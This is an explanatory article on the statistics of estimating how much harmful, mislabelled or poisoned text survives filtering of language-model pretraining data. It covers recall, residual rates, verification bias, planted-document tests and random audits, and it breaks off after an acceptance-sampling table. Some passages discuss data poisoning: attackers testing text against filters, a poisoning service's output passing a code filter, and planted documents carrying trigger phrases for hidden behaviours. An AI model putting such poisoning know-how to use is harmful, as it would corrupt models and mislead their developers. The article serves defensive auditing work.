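# Estimating how much mislabelled, harmful or poisoned text remains in filtered training data

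## What filtering does and which error rates matter

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, usually from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit maintains. A raw crawl contains news, recipes and forum threads, but also spam, pornography, hate speech, machine-generated filler and occasionally working instructions for something dangerous. Developers therefore filter the crawl by running every document through a series of automatic tests and discarding the ones that fail. They then train the model on the documents that pass, called the *kept set*.

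No automatic filter catches all bad text, and nobody can read billions of documents to find what remains, so developers have to estimate the amount from a limited number of checks. The estimate depends heavily on what the filters do and on what counts as "bad". Several error rates have similar names but can give very different impressions of the same corpus.

### From a raw crawl to a training set

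Olmo 3 is a good case to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code along with the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They used simple rules about web addresses and text to cut this to 38.7 billion.

| Reason for removal | Documents removed (billions) |
|---|---|
| Banned words in the web address | 2.3 |
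| Too short or too long | 103.4 |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 56.5 |
| Heavy internal repetition | 32.1 |
| Little left after boilerplate lines are cut | 7.1 |
| Not in English | 6.2 |
| Too few sentences, or too many suspect ones | 9.3 |

The rows add up to about 3 billion more than the overall drop, so the individual figures are approximate. The pipeline discards 85% of the web, mostly for quality control rather than safety. Only the address rule targets adult sites, and it removed about 1% of the pool. Nearly everything else was removed because it looked too short, too garbled or too repetitive to be useful.

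The count beside each step also depends on the order of the steps, since a document that fails two tests is counted only under the earlier one. Ettinger and colleagues ran their English filter late, because it is slow, and it removed 2.4% of the pool. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied a similar filter on its own to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 28.2% of the tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) remained. In their main result, large models that trained for long enough predicted text better after learning from the unfiltered sample than from any of five filtered versions, which gives developers a reason to loosen their quality rules. The samples were small, at most 10 billion tokens, and the authors expect the effect to extend to all of Common Crawl only with very large amounts of compute. If developers drop the quality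 rules, the safety filters will have to deal with the harmful text those rules used to catch by accident.

After applying the rules, Ettinger and colleagues deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents, then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion, and finally long passages that recur across documents, which left 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and the training mix repeats the best pages up to seven times. Both deduplication and repetition affect any later count of bad documents, because a thousand identical copies of a spam page become one document, and a harmful page in the top tier may appear in the mix seven times.

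Filters aimed at harm vary much more. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering strategies into eight groups, including address blocklists, word lists, toxicity classifiers and human review. They then ran seven filters on the same Common Crawl samples and looked at sentences that mention a named person. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed about 0.1% of these sentences. A quality filter that favours text resembling pages popular on Reddit removed between 33% and 45%, depending on the gender and origin of the people named.

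Some recent reports describe their filters only in general terms. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists a blocklist of malicious domains, a language filter, a classifier for sensitive content and near-duplicate removal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filtering of sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later models.

Many pipelines save money by running a cheap test first and an expensive one only on the documents it flags. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a model that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. Its filter first searched every document for terms from a word list, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents passed on that test alone. For the last phase of training, using the word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding a trained classifier to review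 the documents the list had caught reduced this to 4.96%. Statisticians call such a first pass *blocking*. Its weakness is that a dangerous document that avoids the listed words never reaches the classifier.

A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen *threshold*. The error rates depend as much on the threshold as on the classifier, so a single accuracy figure can't adequately describe a filter. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, their classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. For filtering, they set the threshold much lower. The classifier then removed 99% of the medical documents in their test set, but more than half of what it removed was not medical, and filtering removed a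 fifth of the corpus's tokens. To collect clean examples of medical text, they set the threshold high, and 94% of the selected documents were medical, but the classifier found only 51% of the medical documents.

### Mislabelled, harmful and poisoned documents

A mislabelled document has the wrong tag, such as the wrong language or topic. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes a large multilingual corpus, reports that the corpus's Bosnian section is mostly Serbian. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) reports Czech pages in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, even though that corpus's pipeline had already checked the language. Someone who knows the subject or language can measure such errors by comparing the tags with the text. This can be harder when languages are closely related, but there is usually a correct tag.

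People disagree about what counts as harmful text. An article on suicide prevention and a page that promotes suicide share much of their vocabulary. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, therefore separate "toxic" pages, which promote or enable harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss the same subjects neutrally. They used a language model to label pages sampled from FineWeb, a filtered English corpus, and classed 3.9% as toxic and 10.6% as topical. Counting every page that touches on a harmful subject would give about 14.5%, nearly four times the toxic share.

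Automatic judges differ just as widely. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrail models, which developers normally use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on 257,210 sentences that four pretraining filters had all passed. One guardrail flagged 3,921 sentences as unsafe and another flagged 10,800. Much of the disagreement comes from the models' different rules for what counts as unsafe. Most of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters screens for, while three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxic or demeaning language.

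Counting harmful documents requires a written definition of "harmful". Glarou and Jaggi's definition of "medical" shows how specific such a definition has to be. It includes human anatomy, virology and medical devices, and excludes psychiatry, public health and cosmetic surgery. Under it, labellers judge a document by its subject and disregard its vocabulary. A reader might dispute the exclusions, but the resulting count would have a fixed meaning, and a second team could repeat it.

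A *poisoned document* is one that somebody placed in the data on purpose to change how the trained model behaves. Its text may look like a decent encyclopaedia entry, so even a careful reader with a good definition of harm can pass it. *Provenance*, the record of where the data came from and who handled it, may be better evidence than the wording. The attacker can also test a text against known filters before publishing it, so a filter's success on ordinary harmful pages is a poor guide to its success on poison. Even a tiny share of poisoned documents can matter, because a small absolute number can be enough to affect a model.

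### From recall to what is left

The *prevalence*, *p*, is the share of documents in a collection that are bad before filtering. A filter's *recall*, *R*, is the share of bad documents that it removes, and its *miss rate* is 1 − *R*. The *false-positive rate*, *F*, is the share of good documents that it wrongly removes. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are bad. For example, the fast topic classifier in Olmo 3 has a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.575 for its "Adult Content" category. Most pages it assigns to the category belong there, but it misses more than two in five of the pages that should be included.

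Unlike these rates, the *residual rate* describes the kept set. It is the share of kept documents that are bad. Lawyers searching company files for evidence call it elusion, and statisticians call it the false omission rate. The *residual count* is the number of bad documents in the kept set.

The residual rate follows from the other quantities in a few steps. Out of *N* documents, *Np* are bad, and the filter misses *Np*(1 − *R*) of them. Of the *N*(1 − *p*) good documents it keeps *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*). Dividing the bad documents kept by all the documents kept cancels *N*:

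residual rate = *p*(1 − *R*) / [*p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 1 million are harmful, so *p* is 0.1%. The filter has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Removed | 980,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,970,000 |
| Kept | 20,000 | 989,010,000 | 989,030,000 |

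The filter catches 98% of the harmful documents, and only about 20 in every million documents it keeps are harmful, but 20,000 harmful documents still go into training. A developer could truthfully publish any one of these figures, and readers' impression of how clean the data is would differ considerably depending on which one it chose. The number of harmful documents also grows with the corpus. At the same residual rate, a pool of 9.7 billion documents, the size of Olmo 3's after deduplication, would contain roughly 196,000.

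Precision in the example is 8.9%, because harmless documents are so much more common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the 98% of harmful documents caught. Precision has little bearing on how much harmful text remains, however. If the false-positive rate rose to 10%, precision would fall below 1% and the developer would lose about 90 million more harmless documents, but the residual rate would rise only from 20 to 22 per million. When bad documents are rare, the residual rate is close to *p*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *F*), so it depends almost entirely on the prevalence and the miss rate.

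Prevalence is the easier of those two to forget. If the same filter ran on a corpus with 10 million harmful documents instead of 1 million, recall would still be 98%, but 200,000 harmful documents would get through, or about 204 per million kept. Precision would rise from 8.9% to about 50%, so the filter would look better even though its output contained ten times as many harmful documents. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects precision's dependence on prevalence to the base-rate fallacy, which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel analysed in 1980. People commit this fallacy when they judge a positive test without asking how common the condition is.

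The formula uses a single figure for recall, which in practice is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose 900,000 of the million harmful documents are crude pornography, and the filter misses 900 of them. The other 100,000 are technical instructions in sober prose, and it misses 19,100 of those. Overall recall is 98%, but recall for the instructions is about 81%, and they make up nearly all of the 20,000 documents that remain. If the developer is most worried about the instructions, overall recall is close to useless, and the estimate needs the prevalence and recall for that category alone.

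Counting documents also ignores their length. In Slovak FineWeb2, Šuppa and colleagues found a machine-generated content farm that made up 5.32% of the documents but 12.3% of the words, because its pages averaged 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus. If the harmful survivors in the example were longer than average by the same factor, 20 in every million documents would account for about 47 in every million words. A model trains on tokens, so the share of tokens is often the better measure of exposure, and repeated pages should be counted as many times as they appear in training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a standard report card for training data that gives the frequency of harmful content per million tokens. For poison, the number of documents is more informative, because a handful of short ones might matter.

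A developer's logs give only the last column of the table, the totals removed and kept. Reviewers can read a sample of the removed documents and find that about 8.9% are harmful, which yields the 980,000, but they cannot work out from this that the filter missed 20,000. If the crawl had contained 2 million harmful documents and the filter had caught the same 980,000, the logs and the removed documents would look practically identical, but recall would be 49% and more than a million harmful documents would be in the training data. Statisticians use the term *verification bias* for the error that comes from checking only what the filter flagged.

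## Tests of filters on labelled and planted documents

Developers usually measure a filter's recall on a labelled test set, because reading the documents it removed cannot show how many bad ones it missed. They collect documents they already know to be good or bad, run the filter on all of them, and count how many of the bad ones it catches. Multiplying the miss rate by the number of bad documents in the crawl gives an estimate of how many remain after filtering.

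That multiplication assumes that the filter misses bad documents in the crawl as often as it misses them in the test set. The two rates can differ a lot, because test documents tend to come from wherever labels are easy to get. A developer worried about weapons biology can download thousands of virology papers, but the crawl also contains forum posts, exam notes and badly scanned handouts, which may use other words for the same things. When no suitable documents exist, a developer can ask a language model to write some, but these may be tidier and more on topic than a rambling web page with one dangerous paragraph.

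Setting the threshold on the test documents can also inflate measured recall. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold until the filter catches all 20 bad documents in a test set. Measured recall is then 100%, but another bad document from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 21 scores. It has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring lowest and getting through, so the expected miss rate is nearly 5%. With 200 bad documents, it would be about 0.5%. Developers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on one batch of documents and measuring recall on another.

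### Synthetic test documents

An Anthropic study shows that tests on synthetic documents can be misleading. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They had no labelled documents, so they generated them. To produce harmful documents, they had a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answer questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. To produce harmless ones, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

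The six classification methods tested ranged from matching a list of suspicious names to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content and asking it to judge each document. Most were compared by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, with 0.94.

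These F1 scores are high, but they do not determine the miss rate. An F1 of 0.94 is consistent with any recall from 89% (with perfect precision) to 100% (with 89% precision). Even for the synthetic documents, the smaller model's miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 11%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small classifier. They tested the classifier alone, with the list of names also flagging documents, and with the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. To compare these filters, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples, and tested both models on the WMDP questions.

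Adding the best-scoring classifier made the filter worse, which the F1 scores had not indicated. The small classifier alone reduced accuracy on the weapons questions, as intended, but the two-step version slightly raised it. The list of names brought no consistent benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt. The order of the steps may also matter. If the second classifier reviewed only what the first had flagged, as is usual in such filters, it could only put documents back, including any harmful ones it misjudged.

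Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the kind of weapons information the filter was meant to remove, which is evidence of good precision. They report no such review of the documents the filter kept, so the post contains no direct measurement of what remained.

The evidence about the remaining harmful text comes from tests of the trained models. At the chosen threshold, filtering cut accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests.

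The remaining 5.8 points could come from harmful documents the filter missed, from harmless science or from clues in the answer options. The experiment cannot separate these sources, so it does not show that two thirds of the harmful documents were still in the data. Knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology probably helps with some of the questions, and the options reveal the answers to others. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the answer options from the biology part of WMDP, all three chose correctly for 32% of the items. The experiment and the synthetic test also both rely on WMDP questions, so neither would detect remaining documents on a dangerous subject that WMDP leaves out.

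### Labels on flagged documents only

O'Brien and colleagues tested their *Deep Ignorance* filter on real scientific papers. To build its word list, they took 15,231 papers that biosecurity experts had linked to dangerous biology and had a language model extract technical terms that rarely appear in general text. After a second round of checks, they kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a mixed collection of biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.

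The test set included another 2,444 papers from the same collection and 7,338 versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The word list caught 98.02% of these 9,782 documents. This is good evidence about scientific papers, though the percentage may be a little too high, because the terms came from similar papers and a rewritten paper probably keeps much of its technical vocabulary.

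Dangerous knowledge on the web might look quite different from that in papers, so O'Brien and colleagues added web documents to the test. A language model had judged 1,027 of these to be dangerous and 6,637 to be harmless. The word list had already flagged all of the added documents, so its recall of 98.21% on the enlarged set doesn't show that it works as well on web pages as on papers.

The published tables make it possible to work out what happened:

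| Dangerous documents in the test | Number | Caught by the word list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 9,782 | 9,588 | 98.02% |
| Web documents | 1,027 | 1,027 | 100% |
| Both together | 10,809 | 10,615 | 98.21% |

The row for web documents is inferred because O'Brien and colleagues do not report it separately. A recall of 98.02% on 9,782 documents means 194 misses. If the list also caught all 1,027 harmful web documents, the same 194 misses out of 10,809 would give a recall of 98.21%, which is the published figure. Precision fell from 58.28% to 44.02%, as expected if the list also flagged all 6,637 harmless web documents.

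The 98.21% figure therefore adds no information about how much the word list misses on the web. Recall rose only because the test now included 1,027 documents that the list was certain to catch. The labels on these flagged web pages are still useful for testing the second stage of the filter, a trained classifier that reviews only what the word list flags.

The labels leave the word list's recall uncertain. The list flagged 34.5 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining data. Of about 75,000 flagged web documents that the language model labelled, 11.4% were dangerous. If that share holds for all flagged documents, the list caught about 3.9 million dangerous ones. Its recall then depends on how many dangerous documents were among the roughly 375 million it passed.

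| Dangerous share of the documents passed | Documents missed | Recall on the web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,750 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |

The labelled documents would look the same in all three cases. The third case is implausible, partly because models trained on the filtered data knew little about the subject, but the labels don't rule it out.

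This is verification bias, a problem long known in medicine. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a standard example, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they have little information about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive results makes a test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall, look higher than it is. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias, and another review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

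Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction for cases where researchers have also checked some of the negative results. Its simplest form scales up the misses found in that sample to all the negatives. This works badly when misses are rare, as they are in a filtered corpus. In the running example, the filter removes 980,000 harmful documents and leaves 20,000 among the 989 million it keeps. If reviewers read 10,000 of the kept documents, about four times in five they will find nothing harmful, and the corrected recall will be 100%. If they find a single harmful document, it stands for about 98,900 in the kept set, and the corrected recall drops to 91%. The simulation study on PSA testing includes a warning about samples like this, with few false negatives.

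*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a classifier to rate documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and treated the 4.7% that scored 3 or more as harmful. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 rate some of these documents again. Of 975 that the classifier had scored 5, Claude rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Many of the false alarms were web domain records, spam, safety data sheets or source code. The researchers acknowledge that they audited only documents scoring 3 or more, so the audit can't show how many harmful documents scored lower. The 4.7% is therefore a poor estimate of prevalence, since it includes many harmless documents and leaves out an unknown number of harmful ones.

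### Recall at different thresholds

Glarou and Jaggi avoided verification bias in *DETER* by labelling documents before any filter had selected them. They took a random sample of 50,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and had a language model judge five times whether each was medical, keeping the majority answer. On 300 documents that they also labelled by hand, the model's labels had an F1 of 0.89. They trained a classifier on one part of the sample, chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a second part, and measured the results on a third. The random sample could include medical pages with unusual wording that a word list would have missed.

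The table shows F1 and the error rates at each of the classifier's three thresholds. The F1 values in the first and last rows, and the precision in the middle row, are calculated from the published figures.

| Threshold | Medical documents caught | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, for filtering | 99% | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Highest F1 | 85% | about 0.72 | 0.78 |
| High, for collecting clear examples | 51% | 0.94 | 0.66 |

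The low threshold has a much worse F1 than the threshold with the highest F1, but it misses only 1% of the medical documents instead of 15%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, whereas a developer removing dangerous text may accept losing many harmless pages to catch one more harmful one. A published F1 therefore gives little idea of how much harmful text remains unless the developer also reports recall at the threshold used for filtering.

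The 99% figure depends on the language model's labels being right, and an F1 of 0.89 against hand labels means that some are wrong. The bigger obstacle to using this approach for harmful text is that harmful documents may be too rare. A random sample contains plenty of medical pages, but if only 0.1% of documents were harmful, a sample of 50,000 would include about 50, which the developer would have to divide between training, choosing the threshold and testing. If one in a million were harmful, the sample would probably include none.

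### Planting known documents

For rare kinds of harm, a developer can plant bad documents in the crawl. The developer writes or collects, say, 500 of them, records an identifier for each, and mixes them into the raw data before the first filtering step. The pipeline then runs as usual, and the developer counts how many of the 500 remain in the filtered data. Because the planted documents go through every step, this tests the language filters, quality rules and deduplication as well as the harm classifier, unlike a test of the classifier alone.

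Before training starts, the tester has to delete any planted documents that passed the filter, or the test will add harmful text to the data. The released training mix for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, still contains 60,000 planted documents, some with trigger phrases meant to create hidden behaviours. The researchers added the documents for experiments that they did not pursue in the paper.

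Suppose the filter catches 490 of the 500. The estimated recall is 98%, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 96.35% to 99.04%. If the true recall were 96.35%, the filter would catch 490 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99.04%, the filter would catch 490 or fewer just as rarely.

To turn this into a residual count, the tester also needs to know how many real harmful documents the filter removed. In the running example, reviewers estimated this at 980,000 by reading a sample of the removed documents. If the filter caught a share *R* of all the harmful documents, there must have been 980,000/*R* to begin with, which leaves

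residual count = 980,000 × (1 − *R*)/*R*

With *R* at 98%, the estimate is that 20,000 target documents remain. The interval for *R* gives a range of about 9,500 to 37,000, before allowing for any error in the 980,000. The tester does not need to know the prevalence in advance. Planting can also distinguish this filter from one that removed the same 980,000 documents when 2 million were present. That filter would have a recall of 49% and should catch only about 245 of the 500 planted documents.

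The interval assumes that the 500 documents are independent. If the tester wrote 50 originals and had a language model produce ten versions of each, all ten might pass or fail together. In the worst case, the result would be no more informative than catching 49 out of 50 independent documents, and the interval would run from 89% to nearly 100%. The same caution applies to the *Deep Ignorance* test, whose 9,782 papers and rewritten papers came from 2,444 originals.

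Software testers also plant errors, a method called error seeding that *Software Quality* traces to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills at IBM. One member of a test team secretly adds known errors to a program, and the others look for errors of any kind. The share of planted errors they find gives an estimate of the share of real errors they have found.

A 1977 report for the US Air Force, the Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, works through the statistics of planting errors, which it compares to methods for counting animals and fish. In one of its examples, a program has 80 real errors and a tester adds 20. A second person finds 25 errors, 6 of which are planted. That is 30% of the planted errors, so the 19 real ones should also be about 30% of all the real errors, which gives an estimate of 63. If 5 of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would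 have been 80, the correct number, and with 4 it would have been 105. With numbers this small, a single planted error can change the estimate by a quarter or more.

A more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. According to the report, some errors are easy for anyone to spot while others consistently escape notice, so the method may in effect count only the easy ones. Filters also catch some kinds of text more reliably than others. In the running example, the filter catches 99.9% of crude pornography but only 81% of technical instructions written in sober prose. A tester who planted 500 pages, all of them pornography, would expect the filter to miss at most one or two. With a recall of 99.9%, the formula gives an estimate of about 1,000 harmful documents left, when the true figure is 20,000.

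Testers can partly deal with this by planting documents of each kind and estimating recall separately for each. If the tester had planted 200 sets of technical instructions, the filter would have missed about 38, and the weakness would have been obvious. Researchers at the Polytechnic Institute of New York did something similar by dividing errors into classes of difficulty. Planting documents by kind helps only with the kinds the tester has thought of.

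Testers can also rely less on their own imagination when choosing what to plant. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter on software, recommends basing planted errors on data about real faults. For a filter, that could mean planting harmful pages that users or outside researchers found by other means, or text that someone other than the tester wrote to get past filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested a public code-filtering pipeline on the output of a working data-poisoning service and found that 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) starts earlier, with comments injected into web pages, and follows them through each stage of filtering.

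The textbook chapter calls the assumptions behind error seeding "troubling", but still prefers such an estimate to a guess and advises comparing estimates made in different ways. A poor result is easier to interpret than a good one, because a filter that catches all 500 planted documents may still miss harmful documents of a kind that nobody planted. If it misses a fifth of the documents its own developers planted, they have found a real weakness, whatever the rest of the crawl contains.

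## Sampling the documents that were kept

The most direct way to find what a filter missed is to have people read a random sample of the documents it kept. The sample can include odd forum posts and rambling pages that nobody would have thought to plant in a test. Random sampling also avoids verification bias, because every kept document is equally likely to be read, however any filter rated it.

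Reading kept documents is also unavoidable. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari study searches that pass some documents on for review and leave the rest unread. They prove that labels on the documents passed on, which correspond to the ones a filter removes, cannot alone support any useful upper bound on what remains.

The drawback is that harmful documents are rare. In the running example, 20,000 of the 989 million kept documents are harmful, so reviewers would read about 49,000 documents for each harmful one they found. The calculations below assume that reviewers never make mistakes, though real reviewers do.

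### What a clean sample can rule out

Let *r* be the residual rate. A document drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − *r*, so *n* documents are all harmless with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the largest *r* that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *r*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Drug regulators use it too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit on the risk is 3/*n*. That limit can make a side effect nobody has seen seem more common than it is.

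A bound that sounds low as a rate can be very high as a count. If reviewers read 10,000 kept documents and find nothing harmful, the residual rate is at most 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. In a kept set of 989 million, that is about 297,000 documents, nearly fifteen times the true number. Larger samples lower the bound in proportion, but they are also less likely to be clean:

| Documents read | Upper bound if none is harmful | Chance of a clean sample when 20,000 harmful documents remain |
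|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,970,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 297,000 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 29,700 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,970 | about 1 in 600 million |

When reviewers find harmful documents, the bound is the largest *r* that would produce so few hits at least 5% of the time. For rare documents it is about 4.7/*n* after one hit, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three. One hit in a sample of 10,000 raises the bound from 297,000 harmful documents to about 469,000. With a sample of a million, the reviewers would expect about 20 hits, and the bound would be around 29,000, reasonably close to the true number. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, advises collecting roughly 100 positive examples to keep the relative error within 20%. That would take almost 5 million documents in the running example.

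The size of the kept set barely affects the upper bound on the error rate. In *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*, Levine (2014) shows that ruling out an error rate of 1% takes an error-free sample of 277 documents from a collection of 2,000, and 298 from a collection of 100,000. The required sample never exceeds 299. But the number of bad documents that a given rate allows grows with the collection. To rule out 300 poisoned documents among 989 million, reviewers would need a clean sample of nearly 10 million.

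### Elusion tests in court

American lawyers have used samples like these for years. Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over documents relevant to the dispute, and lawyers usually search large email archives for them using search terms or a classifier. They check the search with an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the documents it left behind. Those documents correspond to a developer's kept set.

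Deal Genius ran such a test during a patent dispute with another company, O2COOL. It searched its emails, handed over 54 documents, and then read 2,397 of the 590,706 that remained, of which two were relevant. Philip Favro, the court-appointed special master, describes what followed in his 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*.

Two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 is an elusion rate of 0.083%, or about 490 relevant documents in the whole pile. The exact 95% interval is 0.010% to 0.301%, or about 60 to 1,780 documents. Favro's order gives no interval, and its estimate is roughly 530 because it multiplies a rounded rate by a later, larger count of the pile.

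O2COOL then proposed another search, and Deal Genius found 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search, which had matched only 18 unique documents.

The order was sensible, since reading 18 documents takes little effort, but the 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample. Each document in the pile had about a 0.4% chance of selection, so a properly drawn sample would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. Favro also argues that the many irrelevant emails in the pile skewed the test. These emails make relevant documents rarer, so a sample of that size catches few of them, but they do not bias a random sample.

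Lawyers' usual sample sizes are poorly suited to rare documents. According to Favro, lawyers typically read between 1,000 and 2,400 documents, enough for a margin of error of two percentage points. In Deal Genius's pile, two percentage points is about 11,800 documents. Levine gives an example where 3 of 385 sampled documents are relevant. The standard margin of five points would put the relevant share between −4.22% and 5.78%, but a share can't be negative. The exact method puts it between 0.17% and 2.32%.

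### Low elusion and high recall

Lawyers also disagree about whether a low elusion rate shows that a search worked. Favro mentions that the parties to a case might agree to stop searching if the rate is below, say, 2%. Deal Genius's rate was far lower. Yet if the 54 documents it had handed over were all it had found, its recall would have been only about 10%, and the exact interval for the pile would put recall between 3% and 47%. Deal Genius had produced other documents earlier, so its overall recall may have been higher.

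In Levine's example, 1% of a collection is relevant and 1% of the documents left after a search are relevant, so the search did no better than picking documents at random. Similarly, a filter that catches nothing will leave a very low residual rate if the crawl had hardly any harmful text.

How much this objection matters for training data depends on what the developer claims. A sample of the kept set is the right evidence for a claim that at most 297,000 harmful documents remain. A claim that the filter catches most harmful documents also requires an estimate of how many it removed. In the running example that number is 980,000, so a clean sample of 10,000 kept documents shows that recall is at least 980,000/(980,000 + 297,000), or 77%.

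If the 980,000 is an estimate from a sample, recall could be lower. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari handle this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error between the two samples. Suppose reviewers also read 10,000 removed documents and find 893 harmful ones. With a 2.5% chance of error for each sample, at least about 919,000 harmful documents were removed and at most about 365,000 remain, so recall is at least about 72%.

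Ignoring sampling uncertainty can make recall look much better than it is. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the example of a search that finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it leaves behind. Its recall is 25%, but estimates based on samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%. About one time in twenty, the unretrieved sample contains no relevant documents, and estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search and report only a point estimate have an incentive to keep the sample small.

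A sample can also leave out part of the collection. In a common kind of legal review, a classifier ranks the documents, and reviewers read the highest-ranked ones and mark each as relevant or not. The elusion test then samples only the documents nobody read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, gives a hypothetical case in which this test puts recall at 76%. Samples of the documents that were read then show that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant ones, which lowers recall to 37%. Forrest also cites a June 2026 study in which an elusion test gave a recall of 100%, while an expert's review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64%. In April 2025, a judge in litigation over insulin prices refused to accept a test based only on the unread documents. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who tend to benefit from stricter tests, but this does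 not affect the arithmetic.

A developer with a two-stage filter could make the same mistake by sampling only the documents that the word list passed. In *Deep Ignorance*, such a sample would leave out the documents that the word list flagged and the classifier put back, which were about 4.4% of the documents in the last phase of training. These are probably more likely to be dangerous than the average kept document.

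### Acceptance sampling and stopping rules

Sometimes a developer mainly needs to decide whether a corpus is clean enough to train on. Manufacturers use *acceptance sampling* to make the same kind of decision about batches of parts. They set a limit on defects, inspect a random sample, and accept the batch if the sample contains no more than a fixed number of defects. Levine applies this method to a lawyer who has sorted 2,000 documents. If a checker reads 29 of them and finds no mistakes, the lawyer's error rate is below 10% with 95% confidence.

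A test that allows no defects in the sample needs the smallest sample, but it often rejects good batches. Suppose a developer will train only if fewer than 100,000 harmful documents remain. The table shows the sample size for several versions of the test, each with at most a 5% chance of accepting a kept set that is over the limit. The last column gives the chance of accepting the kept set in the running example, which has a fifth of the permitted number of harmful documents.

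| Harmful documents allowed in the sample | Documents to read | Chance of accepting a kept set with 20,000 harmful documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,600 | 55% |
| 1 | 46,900 | 75% |
| 2 | 62,300 | 87% |
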